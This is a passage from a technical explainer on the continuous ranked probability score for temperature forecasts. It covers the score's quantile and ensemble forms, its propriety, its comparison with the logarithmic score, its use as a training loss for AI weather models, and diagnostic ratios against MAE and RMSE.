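It is also possible to slice the distribution by probability instead of by temperature. Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2020), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, give the result as

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ QL_α dα

where QL_α is the quantile loss of the forecast's α quantile, the same loss that section 2 used for the 0.9 quantile. In the example, the 0.1 quantile is 17.4 °C. It is 5.6 °C too low, which costs 0.1 × 5.6 = 0.56. The median costs 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the 0.9 quantile, only 0.4 °C too low, costs 0.39. Averaging the loss over the ten levels 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 and doubling it gives 1.99 °C again. (Leutbecher's formula has no factor of 2 because his quantile score is already twice as large.)

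In this form, MAE is the part of the CRPS that belongs to the level 0.5, because twice the quantile loss at the median is the absolute error. A model with excellent medians and badly placed outer quantiles will score well on MAE and worse on the CRPS. The formula is also practical for quantile regression, where a model may supply only quantiles at, say, 19 evenly spaced levels instead of a complete distribution. Twice their average loss then approximates the CRPS.

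### Why the true distribution has the best expected score

Suppose that the temperature Y really has the distribution function G, and the forecaster states F. At any threshold x, the outcome 1{x ≥ Y} is 1 with probability G(x) and 0 otherwise, so its mean is G(x) and its variance is G(x)[1 − G(x)]. The identity that singled out the mean for squared error applies here too:

E[F(x) − 1{x ≥ Y}]² = G(x)[1 − G(x)] + [F(x) − G(x)]²

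Integrating over all thresholds gives

E CRPS(F, Y) = ∫ G(x)[1 − G(x)] dx + ∫ [F(x) − G(x)]² dx

The first integral is the expected score of the true distribution and does not depend on F. The second is zero only if F and G are the same. Distribution functions are continuous from the right, so if two of them differ at one temperature, they also differ over an interval just above it, which makes the integral positive. The CRPS is therefore strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution has the lowest expected score. Gneiting and Raftery state one condition, that the distributions have finite means, and any realistic temperature forecast meets it.

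The foggy valley is a simple test. The true chance that the fog stays and holds the temperature at 12 °C is 70%, and otherwise the valley reaches 18 °C. Between 12 and 18 °C the forecast's distribution function equals the stated chance of fog, so each score is 6 °C times a squared probability:

| Stated chance of fog | CRPS if it stays | CRPS if it clears | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 °C | 1.50 °C | 1.50 °C |
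| 70% | 0.54 °C | 2.94 °C | 1.26 °C |
| 90% | 0.06 °C | 4.86 °C | 1.50 °C |
| 100% | 0 °C | 6.00 °C | 1.80 °C |

Overstating the chance of fog improves the CRPS on the seven days in ten when the fog stays, but worsens it by more in total on the other three. The last row is for a forecast that gives the median as a certainty, and its CRPS of 1.80 °C is the expected absolute error from section 2.

The two integrals also explain how a single score can reward both calibration and sharpness. The second penalises any mismatch between the forecast distribution and the real one. The first measures the spread of the real distribution, which depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has seen this morning's weather maps faces a narrower distribution than someone with only the station's records, and can get a lower expected score by forecasting it. For a normal distribution the first integral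 is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, so halving the real uncertainty halves the lowest expected CRPS the forecaster can achieve. If the forecast already matches the real distribution, narrowing it without knowing more raises the expected score, because the first integral stays the same and the second grows.

In the simulation by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, coverage was close to 90% for all three forecasters, but the expected CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for the one who relies on the mistaken students and 0.80 for the climatological one. The CRPS ranks them correctly, but the mean score has to be decomposed to show whether a forecaster scored worse because the forecasts were vague or because the probabilities were false.

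### Single-number forecasts

A forecast of exactly 20 °C is also a distribution, with a distribution function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 20 °C. If the temperature turns out to be 23 °C, the gap between the forecast's step and the observation's step is 1 from 20 to 23 °C and 0 everywhere else, so the area is 3 °C. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error, so its mean CRPS over many days is its MAE.

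Gneiting and Raftery point out that this allows a direct comparison between a model that issues distributions and one that issues single numbers. However, a lower score for the distribution does not show that its best guess is better. If temperatures follow a normal distribution with a known mean and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the mean alone has an expected absolute error of 1.60 °C, while the full distribution has an expected CRPS of 1.13 °C. The 29% reduction is a real improvement, because the full distribution contains more information, but both forecasts have the same centre. Comparing the centres requires the MAE of both.

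### A four-member ensemble

An ensemble of M members x₁, …, x_M is a distribution that gives each member a probability of 1/M. The averages in the distance form become sums:

CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/2M²) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

Suppose that four members forecast 18, 20, 21 and 25 °C, and the thermometer reads 22 °C. The distances to the observation are 4, 2, 1 and 3 °C, with an average of 2.5 °C. The six pairs of members lie 2, 3, 7, 1, 5 and 4 °C apart, which makes 22 °C. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the second term is 44/32 = 1.375 °C, and

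CRPS = 2.5 − 1.375 = 1.125 °C

The integral has to give the same result, because Zamo and Naveau prove that the two calculations agree for any ensemble. The ensemble's distribution function is a staircase that rises by 0.25 at each member, so the integral is a sum of rectangles:

| Interval | Distribution function | Gap to the observation's step | Squared gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 °C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 × 2 = 0.1250 |
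| 20 to 21 °C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 × 1 = 0.2500 |
| 21 to 22 °C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 × 1 = 0.5625 |
| 22 to 25 °C | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 × 3 = 0.1875 |

The total is 1.125 °C.

The ensemble's median is 20.5 °C, with an absolute error of 1.5 °C. Its mean is 21 °C, with an absolute error of 1.0 °C. A forecaster who issued only the mean, as a certainty, would therefore have had a slightly better CRPS than the ensemble on this day, which can easily happen on any single day.

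The rectangles also show why the CRPS hardly penalizes a model that occasionally produces one absurd member. If the warmest member had been 35 °C instead of 25 °C, the last rectangle would have been 10 °C longer and the CRPS would have risen by 0.0625 × 10 = 0.625 °C, to 1.75 °C. In an ensemble of 50, the squared gap beyond the second-warmest member is only 1/2,500, so the same change would add 0.004 °C. Ensemble size also affects the score, because a small sample from a distribution has a higher CRPS on average than the distribution itself. The fair CRPS removes this bias.

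### Credit for near misses

The logarithmic score is another common way to score a whole distribution. It is minus the logarithm of the forecast's density at the observed temperature, and it is also strictly proper. But it does not account for distance, so probability placed 1 °C from the observation counts the same as probability placed 10 °C away.

Suppose a second forecaster gave a mean of 22 °C and a standard deviation of 0.2 °C before the reading of 23 °C. This forecast puts the chance of 23 °C or more at about one in 3.5 million, compared with 6.7% for the original forecast. Yet its CRPS is 0.89 °C, less than half the original's 1.99 °C, because its probability is concentrated within about 1 °C of the reading. The logarithmic score reverses the ranking, with 11.8 for the narrow forecast and 2.7 for the original.

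Statisticians disagree about whether a score should depend on how far the forecast probability lies from the true value. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo's view that only the probability of a small interval around the true value should count, and reply that atmospheric scientists have argued for sensitivity to distance. For most uses of a temperature forecast, the atmospheric scientists seem right, since a forecast of 22 °C is more useful than one of 20 °C when the temperature turns out to be 23 °C. But for a large miss, the CRPS of a normal forecast is roughly the absolute error minus 0.56σ, so it barely distinguishes an unlikely event from one the forecast had practically ruled out. Anyone who relies on the extreme tails, such as an insurer, has reason to look at the logarithmic score as well.

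### Where the score came from

The CRPS was originally designed to reward people for reporting their probabilities honestly. In *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, Matheson and Winkler (1973) objected that existing scores for continuous quantities depended on the density at one exact value and ignored the probability nearby. They imagined an experimenter who secretly picks a threshold and pays the subject by a quadratic score for the stated probability that the quantity is at or below it. A subject who doesn't know the threshold does best by giving an honest probability for every one. To stop the payment from depending on an arbitrary threshold, Matheson and Winkler integrated the score over all thresholds. With equal weights, the integral is the CRPS with its sign reversed. They also allowed unequal weights, for an experimenter especially interested in part of the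 range.

The same report builds a second family of scores from the problem of a newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to order, which leads to the quantile loss. The report calls the two families "completely different", but the formula in Henzi and colleagues shows that both give the CRPS when every threshold and every level has the same weight. Researchers, including those behind *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), usually cite the journal version, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976), as the origin of the CRPS. The origin may be less certain than these citations suggest. Matheson and Winkler mention in a footnote that someone named Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule by another route, and Gneiting called the score's origins "unclear" in workshop slides.

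Meteorologists began using the CRPS in earnest around 2000. That year, Hans Hersbach published a paper that included the exact calculation for ensembles, the sum of rectangles used above, and split the mean score into components. Leutbecher teaches the calculation from that paper. Gneiting and Raftery placed the CRPS within a general theory of proper scores in a report that appeared as a journal article in 2007. They also extended the distance form to several quantities at once, such as temperature at many stations, by replacing absolute differences with distances between vectors.

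### The CRPS as a training loss

A score that is lowest for the true distribution can also be used to fit a model. Gneiting and Raftery argue that, as the training data grow, the parameters with the best average score approach the true ones, if the model can represent the true distribution. EMOS was the first prominent use of the CRPS for this purpose in weather forecasting. Until then, statisticians had mostly fitted such regressions by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the logarithmic score.

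The formula for the normal distribution shows what training does with each observation. Its slopes are

∂CRPS/∂μ = −(2Φ(z) − 1)

∂CRPS/∂σ = 2φ(z) − 1/√π

The first slope lies between −1 and 1, so an error of 10 °C shifts the mean hardly more than an error of 5 °C, whereas under squared error the shift would double. The second slope is negative when the error exceeds about 0.83 standard deviations and positive when it is smaller, so large errors widen the forecast and small ones narrow it. With the reading of 23 °C, the slopes are −0.87 and −0.31, so a training step would raise the mean and widen the spread. If the errors are normal and the stated σ is right, the second slope averages zero.

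*Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models* (Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues, 2018) compared fitting by maximum likelihood with fitting by minimising the CRPS, using temperature forecasts for 11 places in central Europe. The two fits differed when the forecast distribution was assumed to be normal. For day-ahead forecasts at an Alpine site, both produced distributions that were too wide, and the CRPS fit was better in the centre but had too many observations near the 5% and 95% points. The normal distribution's tails were too thin for the real errors. Maximum likelihood widens the whole distribution to cover a few large errors, while the CRPS penalises them less. Switching to a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, improved the forecasts and made the two fits nearly agree. In simulations where the assumed shape was correct, maximum likelihood was slightly more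 precise. A large difference between the two fits is therefore mostly a sign that the assumed distribution has the wrong shape.

Henzi and colleagues don't choose a shape for the distribution. They minimise the mean CRPS under the single constraint that a higher input, such as a warmer weather model forecast, can't lead to a lower predictive distribution. The solution is unique, and on the training data it also minimises the quantile loss at every level under the same constraint, so using the CRPS rather than a particular quantile loss doesn't change the fit.

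Neural networks that output a mean and a standard deviation can use the normal formula directly. A global AI weather model produces samples of the weather instead, so the ensemble form is useful. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe the model that ECMWF later put into operation as AIFS ENS. To train it, they start two or four copies of the network from the same past state of the atmosphere, feed different random noise into each, and step them six hours forward. They then compute the CRPS of this small ensemble against what the atmosphere did, for each variable and location, and adjust the copies' shared weights.

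An ensemble of only two members would badly bias the ordinary CRPS, so Lang and colleagues start from the fair version. For two members, the fair loss is zero if the observation lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer one. A network can't lower its loss by scattering its members widely, because it draws them independently, and two scattered draws will often land far away on the same side of the observation. However, if all members but one match the observation exactly, the last one can take any value without penalty. Lang and colleagues therefore blend 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one to get the "almost fair" CRPS.

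This loss largely prevents the smoothing that squared error causes. If every member moved to the average of the possible outcomes, the distance between members would fall to zero and the loss would become the absolute error, which is higher on average than the score of the true distribution. In Lang and colleagues' forecasts, the members kept a realistic amount of detail for ten days, while forecasts from the version trained on squared error grew blurrier. ECMWF reports that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have since adopted CRPS training for their own models. A model trained this way also needs less computation to run than a diffusion model, since each forecast step takes one pass through the network instead of many.

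The objection that RMSE favours models trained to minimise it could also be raised against the CRPS. It is weaker for the CRPS because the true distribution, rather than a smoothed forecast, has the best expected score. Models trained to minimise the CRPS still have some advantage when they can only approximate the true distribution, as the fits with a normal distribution did.

Because the loss scores each location separately, it does not directly penalize patterns that look wrong on a map. Early versions of AIFS-CRPS developed spurious small-scale noise in fields that should be smooth, such as the height of pressure surfaces, and Lang and colleagues had to filter the network's starting field at each step to suppress it. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that a new multi-scale loss replaced this filter in the second version. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS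 v2*, the new loss also replaced the almost fair CRPS.

Training with a strictly proper score also doesn't guarantee good calibration. The first version was trained with one, but its spread was too large for several variables outside the tropics. Lang and colleagues suspect that the starting conditions were the cause. In training, all members began from the same state, so the network's noise had to account for all the uncertainty. In real forecasts, they began from the varied states that ECMWF prepares for its physics-based ensemble, which added a second source of spread.

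## How errors of spread reverse a ranking

A model with smaller errors than another can still have a worse CRPS if its forecast spread doesn't match those errors. For normal distributions, a short formula gives the size of mismatch needed to reverse the ranking.

### The expected CRPS of a normal forecast

Suppose a model's errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, while its forecast is a normal distribution with spread s around the predictive mean. The expected CRPS is then the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the observation, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast.

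Measured from the predictive mean, a draw X has variance s² and the observation Y has variance σ². The two are independent, so X − Y is normal with mean zero and variance s² + σ². The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Two draws from the forecast differ by a normal variable with standard deviation √2·s, so the average distance between them is 2s/√π, and half of that is s/√π. Therefore

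E CRPS = √(2/π) · √(s² + σ²) − s/√π

If the stated spread is right (s = σ), this reduces to σ/√π. For a model whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C, the formula gives:

| Stated spread | Average distance from a draw to the observation | Half the average distance between draws | Expected CRPS | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 1.596 °C | 0 °C | 1.596 °C | 41% |
| 0.5 °C | 1.645 °C | 0.282 °C | 1.363 °C | 21% |
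| 1 °C | 1.784 °C | 0.564 °C | 1.220 °C | 8% |
| 2 °C | 2.257 °C | 1.128 °C | 1.128 °C | 0% |
| 3 °C | 2.877 °C | 1.693 °C | 1.184 °C | 5% |
| 4 °C | 3.568 °C | 2.257 °C | 1.311 °C | 16% |

RMSE is 2.0 °C and MAE is 1.596 °C in every row. With a spread of zero, the CRPS equals the MAE. Widening the forecast increases both the average distance from a draw to the observation and the average distance between two draws, but the distance between draws grows fast enough to lower the CRPS only until the spread reaches 2 °C.

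A spread that is 10% too large or too small raises the expected CRPS only about 0.25% above its minimum, and a 20% error raises it by about 1%. Even a poor spread is usually better than none, since the expected CRPS stays below the MAE until the spread reaches about 2.8 (2√2) times its best value.

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, and Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, derive a more general version for forecasts with a constant bias b. With v = √(s² + σ²),

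E CRPS = 2vφ(b/v) + b[2Φ(b/v) − 1] − s/√π

If the model in the table also had a bias of 1 °C, the best spread would be about 2.25 °C instead of 2 °C. A forecaster who can't remove a bias should therefore widen the distribution slightly.

### Smaller errors but a worse CRPS

Model A has the smaller errors, but its forecast spread is only 0.5 °C. Model B's errors are 10% larger, and its forecast spread is correct for errors of that size.

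| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | **2.00 °C** | 2.20 °C |
| MAE | **1.60 °C** | 1.76 °C |
| Stated spread | 0.5 °C | 2.2 °C |
| Average distance from a draw to the observation | 1.645 °C | 2.482 °C |
| Half the average distance between draws | 0.282 °C | 1.241 °C |
| Expected CRPS | 1.363 °C | **1.241 °C** |
| Observations inside the 90% interval | 32% | 90% |

Model A's RMSE and MAE are 9% lower than model B's, but its CRPS is 10% higher. Draws from A's forecast are closer to the observation than draws from B's, but they are so close to each other that the second term of the CRPS subtracts little.

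The cost of A's narrow forecasts comes from its larger misses. The next table compares the two models on days when both miss by the same amount:

| Size of the miss | CRPS of model A | CRPS of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | **0.12 °C** | 0.51 °C |
| 1 °C | 0.73 °C | **0.69 °C** |
| 2 °C | 1.72 °C | **1.19 °C** |
| 4 °C | 3.72 °C | **2.82 °C** |

A has the lower score only when its error is smaller than about 0.94 °C, which happens on 36% of days.

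*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that if a forecast always matches the true distribution, its expected score depends only on the forecast itself. For the CRPS, this expected score is half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Model A's would be 0.28 °C, much better than the 1.36 °C it achieves. Widening A's spread to 2 °C would lower its CRPS to 1.128 °C and put it ahead of B on all three scores.

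How wrong A's spread must be to reverse the ranking depends on how far B is behind. Let c be B's RMSE divided by A's, and suppose that B's spread is right. B's expected CRPS is then cσ/√π, where σ is the standard deviation of A's errors. Setting this equal to A's expected CRPS and solving for A's spread gives

s/σ = c ± √(2(c² − 1))

A loses on the CRPS if its spread is outside these limits:

| B's RMSE compared with A's | A loses if its spread is below | or above |
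|---|---|---|
| 2% higher | 0.74σ | 1.30σ |
| 5% higher | 0.60σ | 1.50σ |
| 10% higher | 0.45σ | 1.75σ |
| 20% higher | 0.26σ | 2.14σ |
| 41% higher | never | 2.83σ |

If B's errors are more than 41% larger than A's, A has a lower CRPS than B even if its forecast has no spread at all. When two models have similar RMSEs, a moderate error of spread is enough to reverse their ranking. With normal errors, a model whose spread was 0.65 to 0.7 times the right value, like that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at short lead times, would rank below a well-calibrated model whose RMSE was about 2% higher, but above one whose RMSE was 5% higher.

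### Knowing which days are uncertain

Two models can also have identical point errors and the same average predicted variance, but differ in whether their predicted spread is wider when large errors are likely. Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C on half the days, when the weather is calm, and 3 °C on the other half, when it is unsettled. Both models have the same predictive means. One uses the correct standard deviation for each type of day. The other always uses √5 °C, or about 2.24 °C, the standard deviation of all the errors together.

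| | Calm days | Unsettled days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, both models | 1.000 °C | 3.000 °C | 2.236 °C |
| MAE, both models | 0.798 °C | 2.394 °C | 1.596 °C |
| CRPS, spread adapted to the day | 0.564 °C | 1.693 °C | **1.128 °C** |
| CRPS, constant spread | 0.693 °C | 1.724 °C | 1.208 °C |

The constant spread raises the CRPS by 7%, mostly because the forecasts are much too wide on calm days. Coverage over the whole period barely reveals the problem, because the constant model's 90% interval contains 89% of observations overall. It contains nearly every observation on calm days but only 78% on unsettled ones.

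Part of the loss comes from the shape of the forecast, because the pooled errors aren't normal. A forecaster who couldn't tell the days apart would get the lowest expected CRPS, 1.195 °C, by forecasting an equal mixture of the two normal distributions. Using this mixture removes 0.013 °C of the 0.080 °C difference. The other 0.067 °C comes from not knowing what type of day it is.

The mean CRPS also gives more weight to unsettled days. Suppose that one model forecasts the right spread on calm days but half the right spread on unsettled days, while another does the reverse. Each is wrong by the same factor on half the days, but the first scores 1.197 °C and the second 1.151 °C. The same proportional error in spread raises the CRPS three times as much on unsettled days, because the CRPS is measured in degrees and both the spread and the forecast errors are three times as large on those days.

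Bolin and Wallin show that this applies to any small error in the mean or spread that is proportional to the true spread. The penalty grows in proportion to σ for the CRPS and MAE, and in proportion to σ² for squared error. It doesn't change with σ for the logarithmic score. They propose a scaled version of the CRPS with the same property, which, written so that lower is better, is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|

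In simulations with 100 observations scattered over a map, the scaled CRPS and the logarithmic score picked the true model more often than the ordinary CRPS. But the scaled CRPS can't score a single-number forecast, because the distance between draws from such a forecast is zero. Bolin and Wallin accept that weighting by scale is sometimes desirable. It suits a heating company whose costs rise with every degree of error, but it's less suitable for judging whether a model's probabilities are equally reliable in all kinds of weather.

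### Too wide or too narrow

The CRPS penalizes forecasts that are too wide and too narrow by different amounts, and which is worse depends on whether the error in spread is measured as a ratio or a difference. If the correct spread is 2 °C, doubling it to 4 °C raises the expected CRPS by 0.183 °C, twice the 0.092 °C increase from halving it to 1 °C. But adding 1 °C to the spread raises the score by only 0.056 °C, less than the 0.092 °C increase from removing 1 °C.

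These results are consistent because doubling the spread changes it by 2 °C, while halving it changes it by 1 °C. A forecast that is too narrow has a worse CRPS than one that is too wide by the same number of degrees, but a better CRPS than one that is too wide by the same factor.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the result for ratios holds for a distribution of any shape, as long as the forecast differs from the truth only in scale. The proof uses the excess CRPS, the squared gap between the forecast's distribution function and the true one:

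D(s, σ) = ∫ [F_s(x) − F_σ(x)]² dx

Swapping the forecast and the truth doesn't change D, because the gap is squared. Stretching the temperature scale by a factor k multiplies D by k, since the gaps have the same heights but extend over a range k times as wide. Therefore

D(4, 2) = 2 × D(2, 1) = 2 × D(1, 2)

In general, a spread k times too large costs exactly k times as much as one k times too small.

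Buchweitz and colleagues tested this on real temperature distributions, whose shapes don't match exactly. From each of 30 climate models, they took 195 simulated monthly maximum temperatures at each of 3,055 places around the world, covering the northern summers of 1950 to 2014. They smoothed the values at each place into a distribution, did the same for the observed maxima, and shifted the model's distribution so that the means agreed. Where the model's spread was too large by some factor, they made it too small by the same factor, which lowered the average excess CRPS for all 30 models. Where the spread was too small, they made it too large by the same factor, and the average excess logarithmic score fell for all 30.

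This is good evidence that the asymmetry doesn't require the forecast and the truth to have the same shape. But the experiment compared long-run climate distributions, not daily forecasts, and it replaced each error with its mirror image instead of correcting it. It doesn't show how often the asymmetry changes which weather model ranks first.

The asymmetry also doesn't mean that forecasters should understate their uncertainty. Suppose that the true spread is equally likely to be 1 °C or 4 °C, and the forecaster must state one normal distribution. Compared with stating the true spread, stating 2 °C raises the expected CRPS by 0.092 °C if the truth is 1 °C and by 0.183 °C if it is 4 °C, so the best single spread is higher, at about 2.3 °C. Buchweitz and colleagues call such a choice hedging, and derive conditions for when a forecaster should widen or narrow the distribution. For the CRPS and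 an exponential distribution, they find that it is better to widen.

### The logarithmic score and overconfidence

The logarithmic score penalises narrow forecasts much more heavily. For a normal forecast with the right mean, its expected excess is

ln(s/σ) + σ²/(2s²) − ½

The last part of this formula grows without limit as the spread approaches zero, whereas the CRPS can't exceed the MAE, however narrow the forecast. With σ = 2 °C, the two scores compare as follows:

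| Stated spread | Excess CRPS | Excess logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 0.234 °C | 6.11 |
| 1 °C | 0.092 °C | 0.81 |
| 2 °C | 0 °C | 0 |
| 3 °C | 0.056 °C | 0.13 |
| 4 °C | 0.183 °C | 0.32 |

The two columns have different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for halving the spread is about 2.5 times the penalty for doubling it. A forecast with a spread of 1 °C therefore has a worse logarithmic score than one with a spread of 4 °C, even though its CRPS is better. Both scores are strictly proper, so the correct spread of 2 °C is best under either.

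Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the logarithmic score penalizes overestimates of scale less than underestimates for normal, Laplace and several other distributions, though not for all. They also find signs of the effect in the rankings of ten leading Covid-19 forecasters. On average, the logarithmic score ranked the four forecasters with the widest distributions two places higher than the CRPS did, and the four with the narrowest 1.75 places lower.

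Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) write in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* that the CRPS penalises overconfidence and underconfidence similarly, and both rather leniently. They cite Machete's *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011), which finds that the logarithmic score gives a better score to the more uncertain of two wrong forecasts, while the CRPS favours neither.

The two results differ mostly because they treat different errors as equal. Machete adds an error to the true probabilities in one forecast and subtracts the same error in the other. Suppose the true chance of a frost-free night is 80%, and two forecasters state 90% and 70%. The squared error in the probability is 0.01 for both, so their expected Brier scores are equal. Their expected logarithmic scores exceed the best possible value by 0.044 and 0.026, so the more cautious forecaster does better. The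 CRPS adds up Brier scores over all temperatures, so it also gives equal expected scores to forecasts with errors of this kind. But doubling and halving the spread don't produce equal and opposite errors in the probabilities, because the wider forecast is wrong over a larger range of temperatures. Both results are correct, but Buchweitz and colleagues' result is more relevant to a model whose spread is wrong by some factor.

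Bosse and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may suit forecasts of hospital bed capacity, where it is better to be too cautious than too confident. The same argument applies to a grid operator who must keep enough power in reserve for an unusually cold night.

### Fitting the wrong distribution

The two scores can also lead to different spreads when modellers use them to fit a forecast. In the example with calm and unsettled days, suppose a modeller must fit one normal distribution to all the errors. Maximum likelihood, which minimises the logarithmic score, gives a spread of 2.24 °C. Minimising the CRPS gives about 1.88 °C.

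| Fitting method | Spread | Expected CRPS | Inside the 50% interval | Inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.24 °C | 1.208 °C | 63% | 89% |
| Minimum CRPS | 1.88 °C | 1.201 °C | 56% | 85% |

The CRPS fit is closer to the target for the 50% interval and further from it for the 90% interval. Neither fit can match the target at both levels, because the errors aren't normal.

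Seven years before the theorem on asymmetry, Gebetsberger and colleagues found a similar pattern in 581,076 pairs of temperature forecasts and observations from 2011 to 2016. At the Alpine site, the normal distributions fitted with the CRPS were narrower than those fitted by maximum likelihood at every lead time. At some lead times, the 90% intervals from the CRPS fits contained too few observations, while those from maximum likelihood contained too many. Across all the stations, each method did better on the score it minimised, so the choice of score partly determined which fit looked better.

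A simulation supports the explanation that the assumed shape was wrong. Gebetsberger and colleagues generated 5,000 observations from a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they fitted normal distributions, maximum likelihood usually gave the larger spread. When they fitted logistic distributions, both methods recovered the true values on average.

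In the real data, replacing the normal distribution with a Student's t distribution lowered the CRPS in 80% of the 311 combinations of station and lead time when they fitted the model by minimizing the CRPS, and in 86% when they used maximum likelihood. They concluded that neither fitting method was better in general.

### How far the CRPS rewards calibration

Because the CRPS is strictly proper, it rewards calibration when a forecaster is choosing what to state. But the better calibrated of two models doesn't necessarily have the lower CRPS.

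If model A stated a spread of 1 °C instead of 0.5 °C, its 90% intervals would contain only 59% of the observations, while model B's would still contain 90%. Yet A's expected CRPS would be 1.220 °C, lower than B's 1.241 °C, because its smaller errors would outweigh the wrong spread. Someone who chose by CRPS alone would pick the badly overconfident model.

Two forecasts can also have the same expected CRPS even though one is much more overconfident than the other. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) gives an example with uniform distributions, in which all values within a range are equally likely. In a temperature version of this example, the outcome is uniformly distributed from 10 to 20 °C. A forecast of 10 to 17 °C contains the outcome 70% of the time, and a forecast of 13 to 17 °C only 40% of the time. Both have an expected CRPS of 1.97 °C, because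 the second forecast's better centring offsets its narrower range. The true distribution still has the best expected CRPS, 1.67 °C, but the other two forecasts can't be distinguished by CRPS despite their different coverage.

Models trained on the CRPS can also have errors of spread. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compared two versions of HRRRCast, an AI model for regional weather, one trained with the almost fair CRPS and the other a diffusion model. The CRPS-trained version had a more realistic spread overall, but its spread was still too small for precipitation and for radar reflectivity, which indicates the intensity of storms. The study attributes this to the difficulty of calibrating forecasts of rare, intense storms. The problem should usually be milder for temperature, which has less extreme tails.

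## Reading the scores together to diagnose a model

RMSE, MAE and the CRPS are all in degrees, so an evaluator can divide one by another and compare the ratio with what a well-calibrated model would produce. These ratios can show that a model's spread is wrong, but the evaluator needs other checks to tell whether it is too narrow or too wide.

### Benchmark ratios

Suppose that forecast errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ every day, and that the model states exactly this spread. The RMSE is then σ, the MAE is √(2/π) times σ, and the CRPS is σ/√π, so

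CRPS : MAE : RMSE = 0.564 : 0.798 : 1

The CRPS divided by the MAE is 1/√2, or 0.707.

Real spreads change with the weather. If the standard deviation on day i is σᵢ and the model forecasts it correctly, then

mean CRPS = (average of σᵢ)/√π

MAE = √(2/π) × (average of σᵢ)

RMSE = √(average of σᵢ²)

The average of σᵢ cancels when the CRPS is divided by the MAE, so that ratio stays at 0.707. But squaring gives the uncertain days more weight in the RMSE, so MAE/RMSE falls. It is 0.774 if the spread is 1.5 °C on half the days and 2.5 °C on the rest, and 0.714 for the calm and unsettled days of section 4. A low MAE/RMSE may therefore mean only that some days are much harder to forecast than others, not that the model has a fault.

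### Too narrow and too wide give the same ratio

Let r be the stated spread divided by the correct one. For normal errors without bias, *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) gives section 4's formula in the form

CRPS = (RMSE/√π) × [√(2 + 2r²) − r]

Dividing it by the MAE gives

CRPS/MAE = √(1 + r²) − r/√2

The ratio is lowest, at 0.707, when r = 1. It rises to 1 when the spread shrinks to zero. It also reaches 1 when r = 2√2, or about 2.83, since √9 − 2 = 1. Solving for r, with q standing for CRPS/MAE, gives two candidates:

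r = √2·q ± √(4q² − 2)

| CRPS/MAE | Spread if too narrow | Inside the 90% interval | Spread if too wide | Inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 1.00σ | 90% | 1.00σ | 90% |
| 0.75 | 0.56σ | 64% | 1.56σ | 99% |
| 0.80 | 0.38σ | 47% | 1.88σ | 99.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.16σ | 21% | 2.39σ | over 99.9% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 2.83σ | over 99.9% |

A model with a CRPS-to-MAE ratio of 0.80 could have less than half the spread it needs or almost twice as much. The coverage of its prediction intervals shows which. Like the CRPS itself, the ratio is insensitive to small errors in spread, so a value of 0.72 is weak evidence about whether the spread is right.

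### Non-normal errors and bias

The benchmarks change with the shape of the distribution, even when the forecast is perfect:

| True and forecast distribution | MAE/RMSE | CRPS/MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.866 | 0.667 |
| Normal | 0.798 | 0.707 |
| Logistic | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| Laplace | 0.707 | 0.750 |

A perfect Laplace forecast has the same CRPS/MAE as a normal forecast with 56% of the right spread. Distributions with two peaks can be further off. In the foggy valley, a correct forecast with a 70% chance of fog has a ratio of 0.70. The ratio would be 0.5 if the true chance were 50%, and 0.9 if it were 90%. In general, a perfectly calibrated forecast can have any ratio from 0.5 to just under 1.

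Bias causes the opposite problem. It barely changes CRPS/MAE, because it increases the MAE almost as fast as the CRPS. Suppose the errors and the forecast both have a standard deviation of 2 °C. CRPS/MAE is 0.708 with a constant bias of 1 °C and only 0.716 with a bias of 2 °C, although the larger bias makes the CRPS 48% higher than it would be with no bias. An evaluator should therefore check the mean error before interpreting any ratio.

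Leutbecher and Haiden describe a more complete version of this reasoning for ECMWF's forecasts in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*. The tool approximates the forecasts and observations at each location and lead time by a normal distribution, then uses the bias, the variance of the errors and the spread to explain why one ensemble has a better CRPS than another. It needs more information than a published table of three scores provides, but it can separate a bias from a fault in the spread.

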